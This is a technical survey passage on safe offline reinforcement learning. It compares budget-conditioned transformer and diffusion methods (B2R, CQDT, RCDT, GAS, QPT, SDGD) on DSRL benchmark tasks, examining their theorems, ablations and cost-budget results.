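B2R also changes how the transformer represents time, by using rotary position encoding. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Rotary encoding first rotates each list by an angle that depends on the token's position, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens. Su and colleagues expected this to help the network follow the budget as it declines step by step.

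### The label becomes a count of the remaining budget

The recorded cost-to-go at step t is the trajectory's total cost minus the cost incurred before t. After the shift, the label is therefore

C(τ) − cost so far + κ − C(τ) = κ − cost so far.

The total cancels out, so the new label contains no information about the trajectory's future cost. It is the same number that the program computes when it counts down the budget at run time. This removes the mismatch between training and use that affects CDT's original labels.

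B2R's safety depends on the filter. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the policy takes an action only if some trajectory that passed the filter took it in the same state with the same labels. The agent then reaches the next state on that trajectory, again with the same labels. The same holds at every step, so the agent finishes the episode with a label that occurs in the filtered data. None of those labels is negative, so the agent stays within its budget. A real network has to generalize between states, and its errors can invalidate this argument. Once the agent has overspent, the label is negative and B2R has no examples to follow.

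The filter also limits what B2R can learn. In the earlier example of trips through a junction, a budget of 5 would make the filter delete the entire dataset, even though stitching two of the trips together would give a trip with zero cost. Su and colleagues do not cover stitching in their analysis.

### Four ways to raise the labels

Su and colleagues compared the constant shift with three other ways of making the first label equal κ:

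- **Average** spreads the unused budget evenly over all steps, as if each had cost slightly more.
- **Random** adds the unused budget at randomly chosen steps. Where costs are 0 or 1, it changes some zeros to ones.
- **Scale** multiplies every label by κ/C(τ), which is undefined for a trajectory with no cost.

Suppose that the trajectory with a cost of 4 has 100 steps, and that 3 units of its cost fall in the first half.

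| Labels | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Random, typical result | 10 | about 4 | 0 |
| Scale | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Run-time countdown, if the policy repeats the trajectory | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Only Shift matches the countdown. With the other three, the policy has more budget left midway through the episode than in the corresponding training label.

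In tests on nine tasks, Shift gave the best balance of return and cost. Scale sometimes got a higher return but exceeded the budget more often, particularly where costs were rare. Average did worse on tasks such as CarCircle, and Random did surprisingly well. All four were better than leaving the labels unchanged. Su and colleagues attribute Shift's success to keeping the original pattern of costs over time. Its match with the countdown is another plausible reason, although that doesn't explain why Random did so well.

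### What the theorems assume

The safety theorem covers episodes of H steps with a cost of at most C_max per step. It assumes that the agent implicitly predicts each step's cost with an average error of at most σ, and that its predicted total is at most κ − δ/2, where δ is a safety margin larger than σH. It then states that

P(C(τ) ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2H · C_max²))

E[C(τ)] ≤ κ − (δ − σH).

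These assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion, because an agent that plans to stay well below its budget and predicts its costs accurately will usually stay within it. B2R's network doesn't output a cost prediction, so a user can't measure σ or check the predicted total.

The second inequality is also false as stated. With a budget of 20, episodes of 1,000 steps, δ = 20 and σ = 0.005, a policy that predicts a total cost of 10 and incurs exactly 10 satisfies every assumption, but the inequality implies an average cost of at most 5. The proof of the first inequality has a related gap, because it shows only that the cost is likely to stay below κ + δ/2. Both inequalities follow if the predicted total is at most κ − δ and the error limit holds at each step regardless of what came before.

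Even then, the first inequality is weak for long episodes. With the same budget, length and σ, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a predicted total of 10, the margin δ is 10. The inequality then guarantees that at least 1.2% of episodes stay within the budget. The corrected bound on the average cost is 15, which is more useful.

A second theorem compares B2R with training on trajectories near the budget. It shows that the best return among all safe trajectories is at least as high as the best return among those with a cost close to κ, because the first set contains the second. The theorem is about the recorded trajectories, and a trained policy may not achieve the best return in either set.

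### Results on the 38 tasks

B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, judged by the usual average over three budgets, and had the highest return of any safe method on 20. Each table cell gives the average return, then the average normalized cost. The scores for the other two methods come from the original benchmark.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
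|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 42; 0.73 | 62; 0.50 | 72; 0.62 | 35 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 34; 0.75 | 52; 0.82 | 18; 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 54; 1.06 | 68; 1.04 | 42; 0.80 | 21 |

Imitating safe trajectories uses the same filter as B2R but takes no requested return or cost. It was safe on 31 tasks, so most of B2R's safety probably comes from the filter. B2R's advantage over imitation is larger in return than in safety, which makes sense because the return token lets a user ask for the best safe behavior instead of a mixture of all of it.

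B2R failed on CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle, with normalized costs of 2.14, 1.90 and 1.36. On CarCircle1 it did worse than CDT, which scored 1.73. On AntCircle, simple imitation of safe trajectories passed with 0.96. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the datasets, in which high returns come with high costs and few trajectories show the precise control needed near the boundaries.

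They also used new CDT results on four tasks to test whether CDT could do as well if the user requested a lower cost than the real budget. The table shows results for requests of 70% and 100% of the budget, with costs relative to the real budget in both cases.

| Task | CDT, 70% | CDT, 100% | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 95; 0.40 | 99; 0.55 | 99; 0.42 |
| CarCircle | 71; 0.61 | 72; 0.90 | 71; 0.68 |
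| Driving, medium road, average traffic | 86; 1.85 | 81; 1.92 | 88; 0.63 |
| Driving, hard road, dense traffic | 19; 0.40 | 25; 0.65 | 48; 0.58 |

On CarCircle, requesting a lower cost made CDT about as good as B2R. On the medium road, it had almost no effect, and CDT's cost stayed near twice the budget. The benchmark had reported a return of 45 at a safe cost of 0.75 for CDT on that road, so B2R's return appeared almost twice as high. In the new test, CDT's return was nearly as high as B2R's, but its cost was unsafe.

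*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) provides independent evidence that filtering the data can work where requesting a lower cost does not. CDT exceeded its budget on eight Goal and Button tasks even when the requested cost was only a fifth of the budget, but it became safe when retrained on selected data. Haroon and Fleming selected whole trajectories with a learned safety score and checked the selection against 200 labels of whether an episode exceeded the budget. Their procedure certifies that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a worse selection. Removing every unsafe trajectory may therefore not be necessary when the limit applies to the average cost.

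### What each part contributes

Su and colleagues removed the parts of B2R one at a time on nine tasks. Without the shift, returns stayed the same, but costs rose on nearly all tasks and often exceeded the budget, as on BallRun, CarCircle and AntVelocity. Every training trajectory was still within the budget, so filtering alone does not make a policy safe if κ is then used as an exact target.

Without the filter, costs also rose and varied more between training runs. This is unsurprising, because the shift would then give a trajectory that costs 30 a set of labels starting at 10 and ending at −20, which would teach the network to exceed its budget. Replacing the rotary encoding with a standard one raised costs and lowered returns on three tasks, including CarCircle.

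None of these tests removed the cost token. After the shift, the token only records the cost accumulated so far, and the filter has already excluded unsafe trajectories. A network trained on the filtered data and conditioned only on a requested return might do almost as well.

B2R also needs enough safe data. Su and colleagues retrained it on random subsets of the safe trajectories, with a budget of 10. With 20% of the trajectories, it stayed safe on two Circle tasks, but with 5%, its cost on both was more than twice the budget. On the medium road with average traffic, the normalized cost was 0.33 with 5% of the data, 2.57 with 20% and 0.09 with 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with Su and colleagues' description of the decline as graceful.

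### One network for each budget

B2R needs κ before training, to filter the data and shift the labels, and the training command in Su and colleagues' released code takes a single cost limit. Testing budgets of 10, 20 and 40 on one task therefore takes three trained networks, so the main results don't demonstrate a zero-shot budget change. Training takes about two hours per task on one Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics processor, which makes separate networks practical for a few budgets but doesn't help a user whose budget changes unexpectedly.

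A network trained for one budget also has no examples of a different starting budget, because every trajectory in its data starts at κ. A larger budget is outside the range of its labels. A smaller one would look as though the agent had already used part of κ before its first step. Cutting the budget mid-episode might work better, since the reduced label could match recorded episodes that had used more by that point. Su and colleagues did not test this.

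In a smaller experiment, they trained one network for several budgets. They filtered and shifted the data separately for budgets of 10, 20 and 40, then merged the three sets. A trajectory with a cost of 4 appears in all three sets, with first labels of 10, 20 and 40, while one with a cost of 30 appears only in the set for 40. The table gives realized costs, converted from the normalized costs.

| Task | Network | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
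|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy road, sparse traffic | One for all budgets | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| | One per budget | 2.6 | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| BallCircle | One for all budgets | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| | One per budget | 8.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| AntVelocity | One for all budgets | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| | One per budget | 4.5 | 9.2 | 13.6 |

The shared network did about as well as the separate ones, and its cost rose with the budget on all three tasks. Both versions exceeded the budget of 20 on the easy road. At a budget of 40, the shared network's cost was 12 to 27 below it, which is acceptable for a ceiling if a higher cost would not raise the return.

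Chen and colleagues list B2R among the methods that adapt to new cost limits without retraining, but this description can apply only to the shared version. The experiment tests that version only on the three budgets used in training, so it is unclear what the network would do with a budget of 15 or 30. A natural extension would be to draw a random budget above each trajectory's cost during training, much as Brahmanage and Kumar's value-based method does for individual actions.

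### Lucky trajectories pass the filter

The filter selects trajectories by the cost they incurred, so in a random environment it keeps risky behavior that turned out well. In the earlier example of a safe action A and a gamble B, filtering at a budget of 5 has the same effect as requesting a cost of at most 5, so the policy exceeds the budget on average. A policy conditioned on a cost of exactly 5 would meet the budget, so treating the budget as a ceiling makes the result worse here.

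The requested return can make the problem worse. If B also earns more than A, a user who requests the higher return gets B every time, at an average cost of 10. Rare but severe costs are the hardest to filter out. If an action costs 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, its average cost is also 10, but 99% of its episodes stay within a budget of 5.

DSRL offers limited evidence on how much this matters. Brahmanage and Kumar treat MetaDrive as deterministic and the two robot simulators as random, and B2R's largest gain in return over safe imitation was on MetaDrive. But the three tasks it failed were all Circle tasks, where the main difficulty seems to be precise control, and it passed every Goal and Button task. Some of those passes were narrow. B2R's normalized cost on PointButton1 averaged 0.96 over budgets of 20, 40 and 80. If its actual cost was the same at each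 budget, it was about 33, well above the budget of 20.

Haroon and Fleming measured how far a policy can exceed the limit used to filter its data. On PointButton2, they imitated only trajectories with a cost of at most 25, and the policy's average cost was 33. Lucky layouts may explain part of this excess. On the Swimmer speed-limit task, where luck should matter less, the limit was 20 and the policy's average cost was 37, so copying errors can be at least as important.

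Filtering by expected cost, for example after relabeling costs with the ESPER method of Paster and colleagues, would account for luck but not for copying errors. It would also require a good model of the environment, which B2R doesn't otherwise need.

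## 2025–2026: adding value estimates to conditioned policies

A conditioned policy trained only by imitation rarely does better than the best safe trajectory in its dataset. B2R, by Su and colleagues, made imitation safer by treating return as a goal and cost as a limit, but it can still only copy whole recorded episodes. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore reintroduce learned value functions, which Decision Transformer had avoided because their errors can compound. CQDT uses values to relabel the dataset, and RCDT adds them to the training loss. GAS estimates which return and cost are achievable and gives the policy these estimates alongside the user's targets. The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) uses values in the loss and again at run time to choose between actions.

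### CQDT: labels that include a better ending

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) introduced value-based relabeling for tasks without costs. It first learns a value function V from the dataset. It then works backward through each trajectory, starting from a return-to-go of zero at the end:

Rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + max(Rₜ, V(sₜ)).

If the value function predicts more reward from state sₜ than the trajectory went on to earn, the prediction replaces that reward in the earlier labels. Suppose one trajectory earns 5 before a junction and nothing after, while another earns nothing before it and 5 after. V at the junction is 5, so the first trajectory's initial label rises from 5 to 5 + max(0, 5) = 10. A user can now request 10 and get the first half of that trajectory. At the junction, the remaining request is 5, which matches the second half of the other trajectory.

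The values come from conservative Q-learning, whose estimates are in theory lower bounds on the true values. Relabeling therefore moves the returns toward the best achievable ones with less risk of overestimating them. A cost estimate should err on the high side, because if a label is too low, the policy can't keep its cost down to that level.

Costs also make the rule harder to apply. If a fast exit from the junction has a return of 10 and a cost of 10, and a slow exit has a return of 2 and a cost of 0, combining the higher return with the lower cost gives a return of 10 at no cost, which neither exit offers. The return and cost labels have to describe the same ending, and the best ending depends on the remaining budget.

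Wang and Zhou (2025) adapted this relabeling to CDT in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, an earlier version of which was presented at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop. Their Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer (CQDT) uses learned values to relabel trajectories, taking into account the trade-off between safety and reward. It outperformed several baselines on a variety of safe offline tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, call CQDT extremely inefficient because it trains many reinforcement learning policies under each constraint. Training that many policies would remove much of the practical advantage of having one policy for all budgets.

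### RCDT: three additions to the loss

The Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT), from February 2026, leaves the labels alone and changes what the network learns from them. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* motivates it with the theorem on joint coverage: if few episodes combine a high return with a low cost, requesting that combination is unreliable. RCDT minimizes

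−Σ W(τ) log π(aₜ | oₜ) − η E[Q_r(s, â)] + λ E[Q_c(s, â)].

Here oₜ is CDT's usual input, aₜ is the recorded action, and â is an action drawn from the policy. The first term imitates the recorded actions, with a weight W for each trajectory. The second favors actions with high estimated future reward Q_r, and the third penalizes actions with high estimated future cost Q_c. Unlike imitation, the last two terms can favor actions that appear in no recorded trajectory.

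The weight is

W(τ) = exp(αR(τ)) · sigmoid(γ(c − C(τ))),

where c is a reference cost. The sigmoid function is near 1 for trajectories far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and near 0 far above it. The table applies the formula to the toy dataset from the discussion of CDT, with illustrative settings of α = 0.02 and c = 10.

| Trajectory | Cost | Return | Weight, γ = 0.5 | Weight, γ = 0.05 |
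|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| B | 7 | 80 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| C | 10 | 75 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 30 | 110 | 0.0004 | 2.4 |

D gets almost no weight when γ = 0.5, much as B2R's filter would remove it for a budget of 10, but it gets more weight than C when γ = 0.05.

The weights depend only on a trajectory's total return and total cost, which are also its first labels. All trajectories whose first labels match a given request therefore have the same weight, so with unlimited data and a perfect network, the weights would not change the first action. They matter because a real network has limited capacity and generalizes from the examples it fits best.

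The penalty λ adjusts during training by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.0003 · (Ĵ − κ)),

where Ĵ is the average estimated future cost of the policy's actions and κ is a reference budget, set to 10 in every experiment. If Ĵ stays at 15, λ rises by 0.0015 per iteration, or 1.5 after 1,000 iterations. If Ĵ falls below 10, λ declines. This is the Lagrange multiplier of earlier methods, but RCDT uses κ only in training. At run time, the user sets the initial cost-to-go as in CDT.

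### From CDT to RCDT

The same researchers ran both methods on 34 DSRL tasks. For each dataset and training run, they used a single trained policy for all three budgets. Each cell gives the average return, then the average normalized cost.

| Simulator | CDT | RCDT | Safe tasks, CDT | Safe tasks, RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 55; 1.09 | 59; 0.95 | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 61; 0.77 | 63; 0.68 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
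| MetaDrive | 40; 0.95 | 69; 0.71 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

RCDT had higher average returns and lower average costs in all three simulators. The clearest gain was in driving return, which rose on all nine roads. On the easy road with sparse traffic, it went from 13 to 82.

The reductions in average cost come mostly from a few tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, the average fell only because of three tasks (CarPush2, CarCircle2 and PointPush2), and the average over the other 14 rose slightly. In MetaDrive, nearly all of the reduction comes from the medium road with dense traffic, where normalized cost dropped from 2.51 to 0.52.

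RCDT still exceeded the limit on CarCircle2 (2.46), CarCircle1 (2.14), PointGoal2 (1.78), CarGoal2 (1.62) and AntCircle (1.19). On CarCircle1 it had a higher cost than both CDT (1.78) and simple imitation of safe trajectories (1.38). Nine of its 29 safe scores were only narrowly within the limit, between 0.95 and 0.99. RCDT also had some advantage in tuning, because the researchers chose η separately for each task from three values but ran CDT with its recommended settings.

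RCDT performed well on poorer data. After the researchers removed the 40% of trajectories with the highest returns from the five speed-limit datasets, RCDT's average normalized cost was 0.47, against 0.69 for CDT, and it stayed safe on all five. When they kept only the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns, RCDT was safe in all 15 tests and CDT in 14, but RCDT had the higher cost in 11 of them. RCDT also earned more reward in most of these tests, so it was using budget that CDT left unused.

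### Which part of RCDT lowers cost

The researchers removed one addition at a time on three speed-limit tasks. Each cell gives the return, then the normalized cost.

| Version | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 63; 0.30 | 61; 0.22 | 79; 0.03 |
| RCDT without the cost penalty | 68; 0.82 | 80; 0.54 | 80; 0.08 |
| RCDT without the weights | 67; 0.76 | 79; 0.78 | 79; 0.04 |
| RCDT without the reward values | 66; 0.49 | 77; 0.52 | 78; 0.01 |
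| RCDT | 68; 0.46 | 80; 0.45 | 80; 0.01 |

The cost penalty lowered cost on all three tasks without lowering return. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents the weights mainly as a way to raise return, but they changed return by only one point per task. They lowered cost about as much as the penalty did on Swimmer, and considerably more on Hopper. The reward values added two or three points of return without raising cost.

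These tasks are a poor test of safety, because CDT was already far below its budgets on all of them. On Swimmer and Hopper, the full RCDT incurred more cost than CDT and earned more reward. An ablation on CarPush2 or PointPush2, where RCDT turned an unsafe policy into a safe one, would show more about what enforces a budget. No version tested had only one of the three additions, so the table can't show the effect of each one alone.

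### GAS: estimating what is achievable

Goal-Assisted Stitching (GAS), also from February 2026, drops the transformer. Liu and colleagues trained CDT on CarCircle with one step of history and with ten, and found almost no difference. They argue that history can prevent stitching, because a network given the start of a mediocre trajectory tends to continue it. Their policy is an ordinary network that takes the current state, the user's two targets, two estimated goals and the time.

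GAS starts training by giving each recorded step many labels. Suppose a car earns 30 at no cost over 20 steps and then incurs a cost of 15. CDT's label for the first of these steps includes the cost of 15. GAS adds a label with a return of 30, a cost of 0 and 20 steps remaining, so a policy near the end of its episode can learn from the 20 steps without cost.

GAS then varies the targets attached to each example. For an example with return R and cost C, it draws a target return between 0.9R and 1.1R and a budget between C and the maximum cost in the dataset. An example with a cost of 4 may therefore be paired with a budget of 5, 20 or 60. Like B2R, GAS treats the budget as a ceiling, but it trains one network on the whole range of budgets. The target return varies much less, so there is still no matching example when the target is far above any return recorded within the budget.

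Two goal functions learn what is achievable under these targets. The reward goal V_r minimizes

|α − 1(A < 0)| · A²,

with α = 0.8. If the estimated cost V_c is below the budget, A is R − V_r; otherwise it is −V_r. The expression 1(A < 0) is 1 when A is negative and 0 when it is not. An estimate that is too low therefore counts four times as much as one that is too high, as in implicit Q-learning. For five equally common returns of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the estimate settles at 78, while an ordinary average would be 70. The cost goal V_c uses the same weights to learn the cost that accompanies the better returns.

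The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, conditioned on both the targets and the goals. Training leaves out examples whose estimated cost is over budget and gives four times as much weight to actions that met or exceeded the reward goal. Half of the examples come from the top 10% of the data by return at each cost level, which mainly speeds up learning.

GAS never computes an estimate from another estimate for the next state, so errors can't build up from step to step. But luck has a larger effect than in implicit Q-learning, which averages over chance before it compares actions. Suppose one action always returns 60, while another returns 0 or 100 with equal chance. Implicit Q-learning would value them at 60 and 50. GAS applies its unequal weights directly to the recorded totals, which would give a value of 80 for the gamble alone. With α raised to 0.99, GAS exceeded its budgets on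 DroneRun, which Liu and colleagues attribute to lucky examples.

GAS also has a limited ability to stitch trajectories together. In the earlier example of trips through a junction, every full-length trip costs 10, so GAS has no full-length example for a budget of 5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GAS selects better segments within safe data and doesn't build new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe ones. It may still do better than CDT after the junction, because it doesn't try to use up the budget. A car that arrives with a budget of 10 could take the zero-cost exit if that exit earned more reward.

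### GAS at tight and loose budgets

Liu and colleagues set budgets at 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest cost in each dataset for the tight tests, and at 70%, 80% and 90% for the loose ones. The table gives average return and normalized cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Returns are relative to the highest return in the dataset.

| Method | Tight budgets | Loose budgets |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | 66; 0.67 | 86; 0.87 |
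| CDT | 67; 1.12 | 80; 0.76 |
| CAPS | 58; 0.69 | 77; 0.75 |
| CCAC | 55; 1.31 | 61; 0.65 |

At tight budgets, GAS got almost the same return as CDT while incurring much less cost. Across these eight tasks and four Circle tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, GAS met the tight limit on all 12 tasks, and CDT met it on four of the 12. At loose budgets, GAS got a higher return than CDT by using more of the cost budget.

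GAS succeeded on CarCircle1, where CDT, B2R and RCDT all failed. Its normalized cost was 0.62 at budgets of 25, 50 and 75, which are close to the benchmark's 20, 40 and 80. Its success on CarCircle2 is less comparable because the tight budgets there were 40, 80 and 120.

In a separate sweep of budgets from 10% to 90% of the maximum cost, GAS's realized cost stayed below every budget and its return rose as the budget increased. CDT exceeded some budgets below 30% and stayed well under the larger ones. However, the researchers usually raised the requested return along with the budget. On AntCircle, the requested return rose from 160 at a budget of 20 to 400 at a budget of 180. Some of the response to the budget could therefore come from the higher return target.

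CarRun is a cleaner test because the requested return was 572 at all six budgets in the main tests. The normalized costs imply a realized cost of about 1 or 2 at budgets of 4 to 12, and about 22 at budgets of 28 to 36. GAS clearly responded to the budget itself, but its return was 99 in both cases, so the extra cost brought no visible benefit. The unequal weights favor higher returns, but the loss does not favor the lower-cost of two equally rewarding actions when both fit the budget.

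In ablations, GAS performed much like CDT with α = 0.5, which makes the goals ordinary averages, so the unequal weights help the policy find better actions. Without the shorter segments, GAS did worse almost everywhere and exceeded some tight budgets, so the segments help with safety when few whole trajectories have low enough costs. Training GAS on CarCircle took 8 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 11 hours and 32 minutes for CDT, and covered all budgets.

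### QPT: values in training and at run time

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, returns to CDT's transformer and its relabeled copies for impossible requests. QPT minimizes

imitation error − α₁ E[Q_r(s, â)] + α₂ E[Q_c(s, â)],

where the imitation error is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The program divides α₁ and α₂ by the average size of the corresponding values, so a task with large rewards doesn't overwhelm the cost term. Apart from this scaling, their strengths are fixed, whereas RCDT adjusts λ during training.

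At each step in use, QPT does the following:

1. It takes 50 pairs of targets with the same cost-to-go and slightly different returns-to-go.
2. The transformer proposes an action for each pair.
3. The program keeps the actions whose estimated future cost is below the remaining budget.
4. Among these, it executes the one with the highest estimated future reward.

SaFormer used a similar filter in 2023, but its critic estimated costs under the behavior policy. QPT's critic estimates the cost of continuing with QPT's own policy, which is the relevant quantity. QPT's published algorithm has no fallback when every candidate fails the check.

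QPT was safe on all 38 DSRL tasks at a budget of 10. Each cell gives the average return, then the normalized cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 42; 0.69 | 62; 0.60 | 71; 0.84 | 38 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 36; 0.74 | 58; 0.44 | 36; 0.13 | 37 |
| CDT | 51; 2.73 | 61; 0.95 | 42; 0.57 | 23 |

Safe imitation passed all but one task, so the best argument for QPT is its return, which was almost twice that of safe imitation in MetaDrive. On the Button tasks, QPT stayed safe but did almost nothing useful. Its return was below that of the worst recorded trajectory on three of the four, with a score of −33 on CarButton2. It scored only 18 on PointGoal2, where RCDT scored 61 but exceeded looser budgets.

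Eight of QPT's costs are between 0.94 and 0.99. Some of these narrow passes may be due to choosing settings after seeing the costs, as with the CDT results from the same tests. The scores also don't directly show whether QPT surpassed the best recorded safe trajectory, because they measure its return against that of the best trajectory regardless of cost.

An ablation on two tasks tests each value term alone, so it separates their effects better than RCDT's ablation does. All versions in this table except the first use the relabeled copies.

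| Version | Hard road, dense traffic | Hopper with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 37; 1.00 | 4; 1.49 |
| Relabeled copies only | 40; 0.94 | 54; 0.65 |
| With the reward term | 48; 0.94 | 85; 0.99 |
| With the cost term | 43; 0.14 | 15; 0.22 |
| With both terms | 49; 0.84 | 69; 0.51 |
| With both terms and run-time selection | 50; 0.81 | 88; 0.45 |

The reward term raised return on both tasks, and on Hopper it raised cost almost to the limit. The cost term lowered cost sharply, but on Hopper it also reduced return from 54 to 15. Using both terms gave a better balance between return and cost. Adding run-time selection then raised return on Hopper by 19 points and slightly lowered cost, but it made little difference on the road task.

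The paper's theorem can't explain these gains because it assumes that the value terms make the best action more likely at every step, which is the effect that needs explaining.

### A penalty trained around one budget

RCDT's reference budget of 10 could weaken its response to a budget of 80. The policy still receives the user's budget as an input, but the penalty discourages cost at every budget, including high ones.

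A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that imitation draws the realized cost x toward the requested cost c with strength w, while the penalty pushes it down. Minimizing w(x − c)²/2 + λx gives

x = c − λ/w.

If w is the same for every request, the penalty lowers all costs by the same amount and the policy responds to changes in the budget as before. But RCDT also gives less weight to costly trajectories, which may weaken imitation at high budgets. The table uses λ = 10.

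| Budget | Realized cost, w = 1 throughout | Realized cost, w = 1, 0.5 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 70 | 30 |

In the last column, the cost only triples when the budget quadruples, and 50 units go unused at the largest budget. The average normalized cost is 0.46, compared with 0.71 in the middle column, so this policy would score as safer on the benchmark even though it responds less to the budget.

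RCDT's published scores are averages over three budgets, so they don't show which of these patterns occurs. Training RCDT with reference budgets of 10, 40 and 80 and reporting the cost at each requested budget would show this, but the paper keeps the reference budget at 10.

The reference also measures something slightly different from the user's budget. The average Ĵ covers steps throughout the episode, including late ones with little cost still to come. If a policy incurs a total cost of 20 evenly over an episode, its average future cost is about 10. The penalty would then push the total toward a value near 20, which is the benchmark's tightest Safety-Gymnasium budget. Q_c also doesn't take the requested cost as an input, so the same action in the same state gets the same estimate whether the user has allowed 20 or 80. That estimate blends the policy's behavior under the various requests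 in the data. CCAC avoids this by giving the budget to its value functions.

QPT's cost values also don't depend on the current budget, and its penalty never relaxes, but its run-time check uses the current budget. In tests of other budgets, both QPT's and CDT's results improved as the budget rose, and QPT did better overall where both stayed within it. The requested return changed along with the budget, so these tests don't isolate the budget's effect either. GAS has the strongest evidence of the three for such an effect, since it trains on random budgets and its cost on CarRun changed with the budget while the requested return stayed fixed.

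### Where estimation errors return

Learned cost values bring back some of the errors that conditioning was meant to avoid, and the harm depends on where a method uses them. In RCDT, the cost estimate affects only training. If it is too low by the same amount everywhere, the ranking of actions stays the same, and the main effect is that λ is too small. A user could still measure the resulting cost by testing the trained policy at several requested budgets.

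QPT compares its cost estimate with the remaining budget at every step, so the estimate's absolute size matters, as it does in CAPS. One version of CAPS was too cautious because its estimates were too high. In QPT, estimates that are too low would allow actions that exceed the budget.

QPT's training makes it more likely to underestimate cost, because it learns two cost networks and uses the lower of their predictions for the next state. This is a standard precaution against overestimating reward, but for cost the cautious choice would be the higher prediction. Unlike C2IQL, QPT also doesn't convert its discounted cost values to totals, so its check may give too little weight to late costs.

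The effect of the number of candidate actions gives a hint of how reliable the values are. On the hard road with dense traffic, QPT's return was 49 with one candidate, 52 with 30 and 48 with 100, and normalized cost stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. More candidates should help if the values rank actions correctly. The researchers attribute the lack of further improvement to biased estimates, since a larger set gives the program more chances to pick an action whose value is wrong. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence that more candidates do harm, but it suggests that searching more of them with the same values would gain little.

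## 2026: diffusion planners that separate the budget from the search for reward

A diffusion planner can estimate a plan's cost before the agent acts, but TREBI lowers that cost using a predictor that must evaluate partially denoised plans. Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, makes the budget an input to the denoising network and uses a separate gradient only for reward. At a budget of 10, SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks, though often with a low return.

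### A limit without a gradient

SDGD aims to draw plans from

p*(τ) ∝ p(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ κ] · exp(αR(τ)).

Here p(τ) is the distribution of trajectories in the dataset. The middle factor is 1 if the cost is within the budget and 0 otherwise, and the last factor gives more weight to high returns. Lin and colleagues derived the same target for TREBI in 2023, so the two methods differ only in how they sample from it.

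Gradient guidance uses the logarithm of each factor. For the middle factor, the logarithm is 0 within the budget and minus infinity beyond it. It is flat on both sides, so no gradient points toward lower cost, whether a plan costs 11 or 500. TREBI replaces the jump with a steep penalty, which requires a cost predictor and a suitable penalty strength.

Chen and colleagues avoid the cost gradient. Multiplied together, the first two factors are, up to a scaling constant, the distribution of recorded trajectories that meet the budget, p(τ | C(τ) ≤ κ). A diffusion model can learn this distribution directly if its training examples are labeled with budgets. For a label to mean "at most κ", each trajectory must be used as an example for many budgets, as in GAS.

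### The budget as a condition

SDGD uses the same classifier-free guidance as Decision Diffuser, with the budget in place of the return:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, κ) − ε(x, ∅)].

If the noise estimate for one entry in the plan is 0.5 without the budget and 0.3 with it, the program uses 0.3 when w = 1. When w = 4, it uses 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.3, which exaggerates the effect of the budget. The program also moves the plan slightly in the direction that raises its predicted return, and a second setting, λ, controls how far.

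Conditioning also avoids TREBI's problem with a partially denoised plan that could end with a cost of either 0 or 20. A network trained to model p(τ | C(τ) ≤ 10) has seen no trajectories with a cost of 20 under that condition, so it would steer the plan toward a cost of 0.

In theory, w = 1 would be enough. As in Decision Diffuser, a larger w acts roughly like an exponent, in this case on the probability that a plan meets the budget. For a finished plan, this probability is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power doesn't change it. In practice, a larger w can compensate for errors in the network and for the pull of the reward gradient.

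Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence against using a gradient for cost than the weak correlation between predicted and true cost for noisy trajectories. They built a version with the roles swapped, using a gradient to lower cost and conditioning the network on the desired return. It exceeded the budget on all five tasks tested. Each cell gives the return, then the normalized cost.

| Task | Roles swapped | SDGD |
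|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 6; 2.01 | −4; 0.63 |
| CarButton2 | 2; 1.11 | −5; 0.62 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 18; 1.92 | 63; 0.34 |
| CarRun | 218; 3.84 | 97; 0.03 |
| DroneRun | 77; 9.38 | 35; 0.58 |

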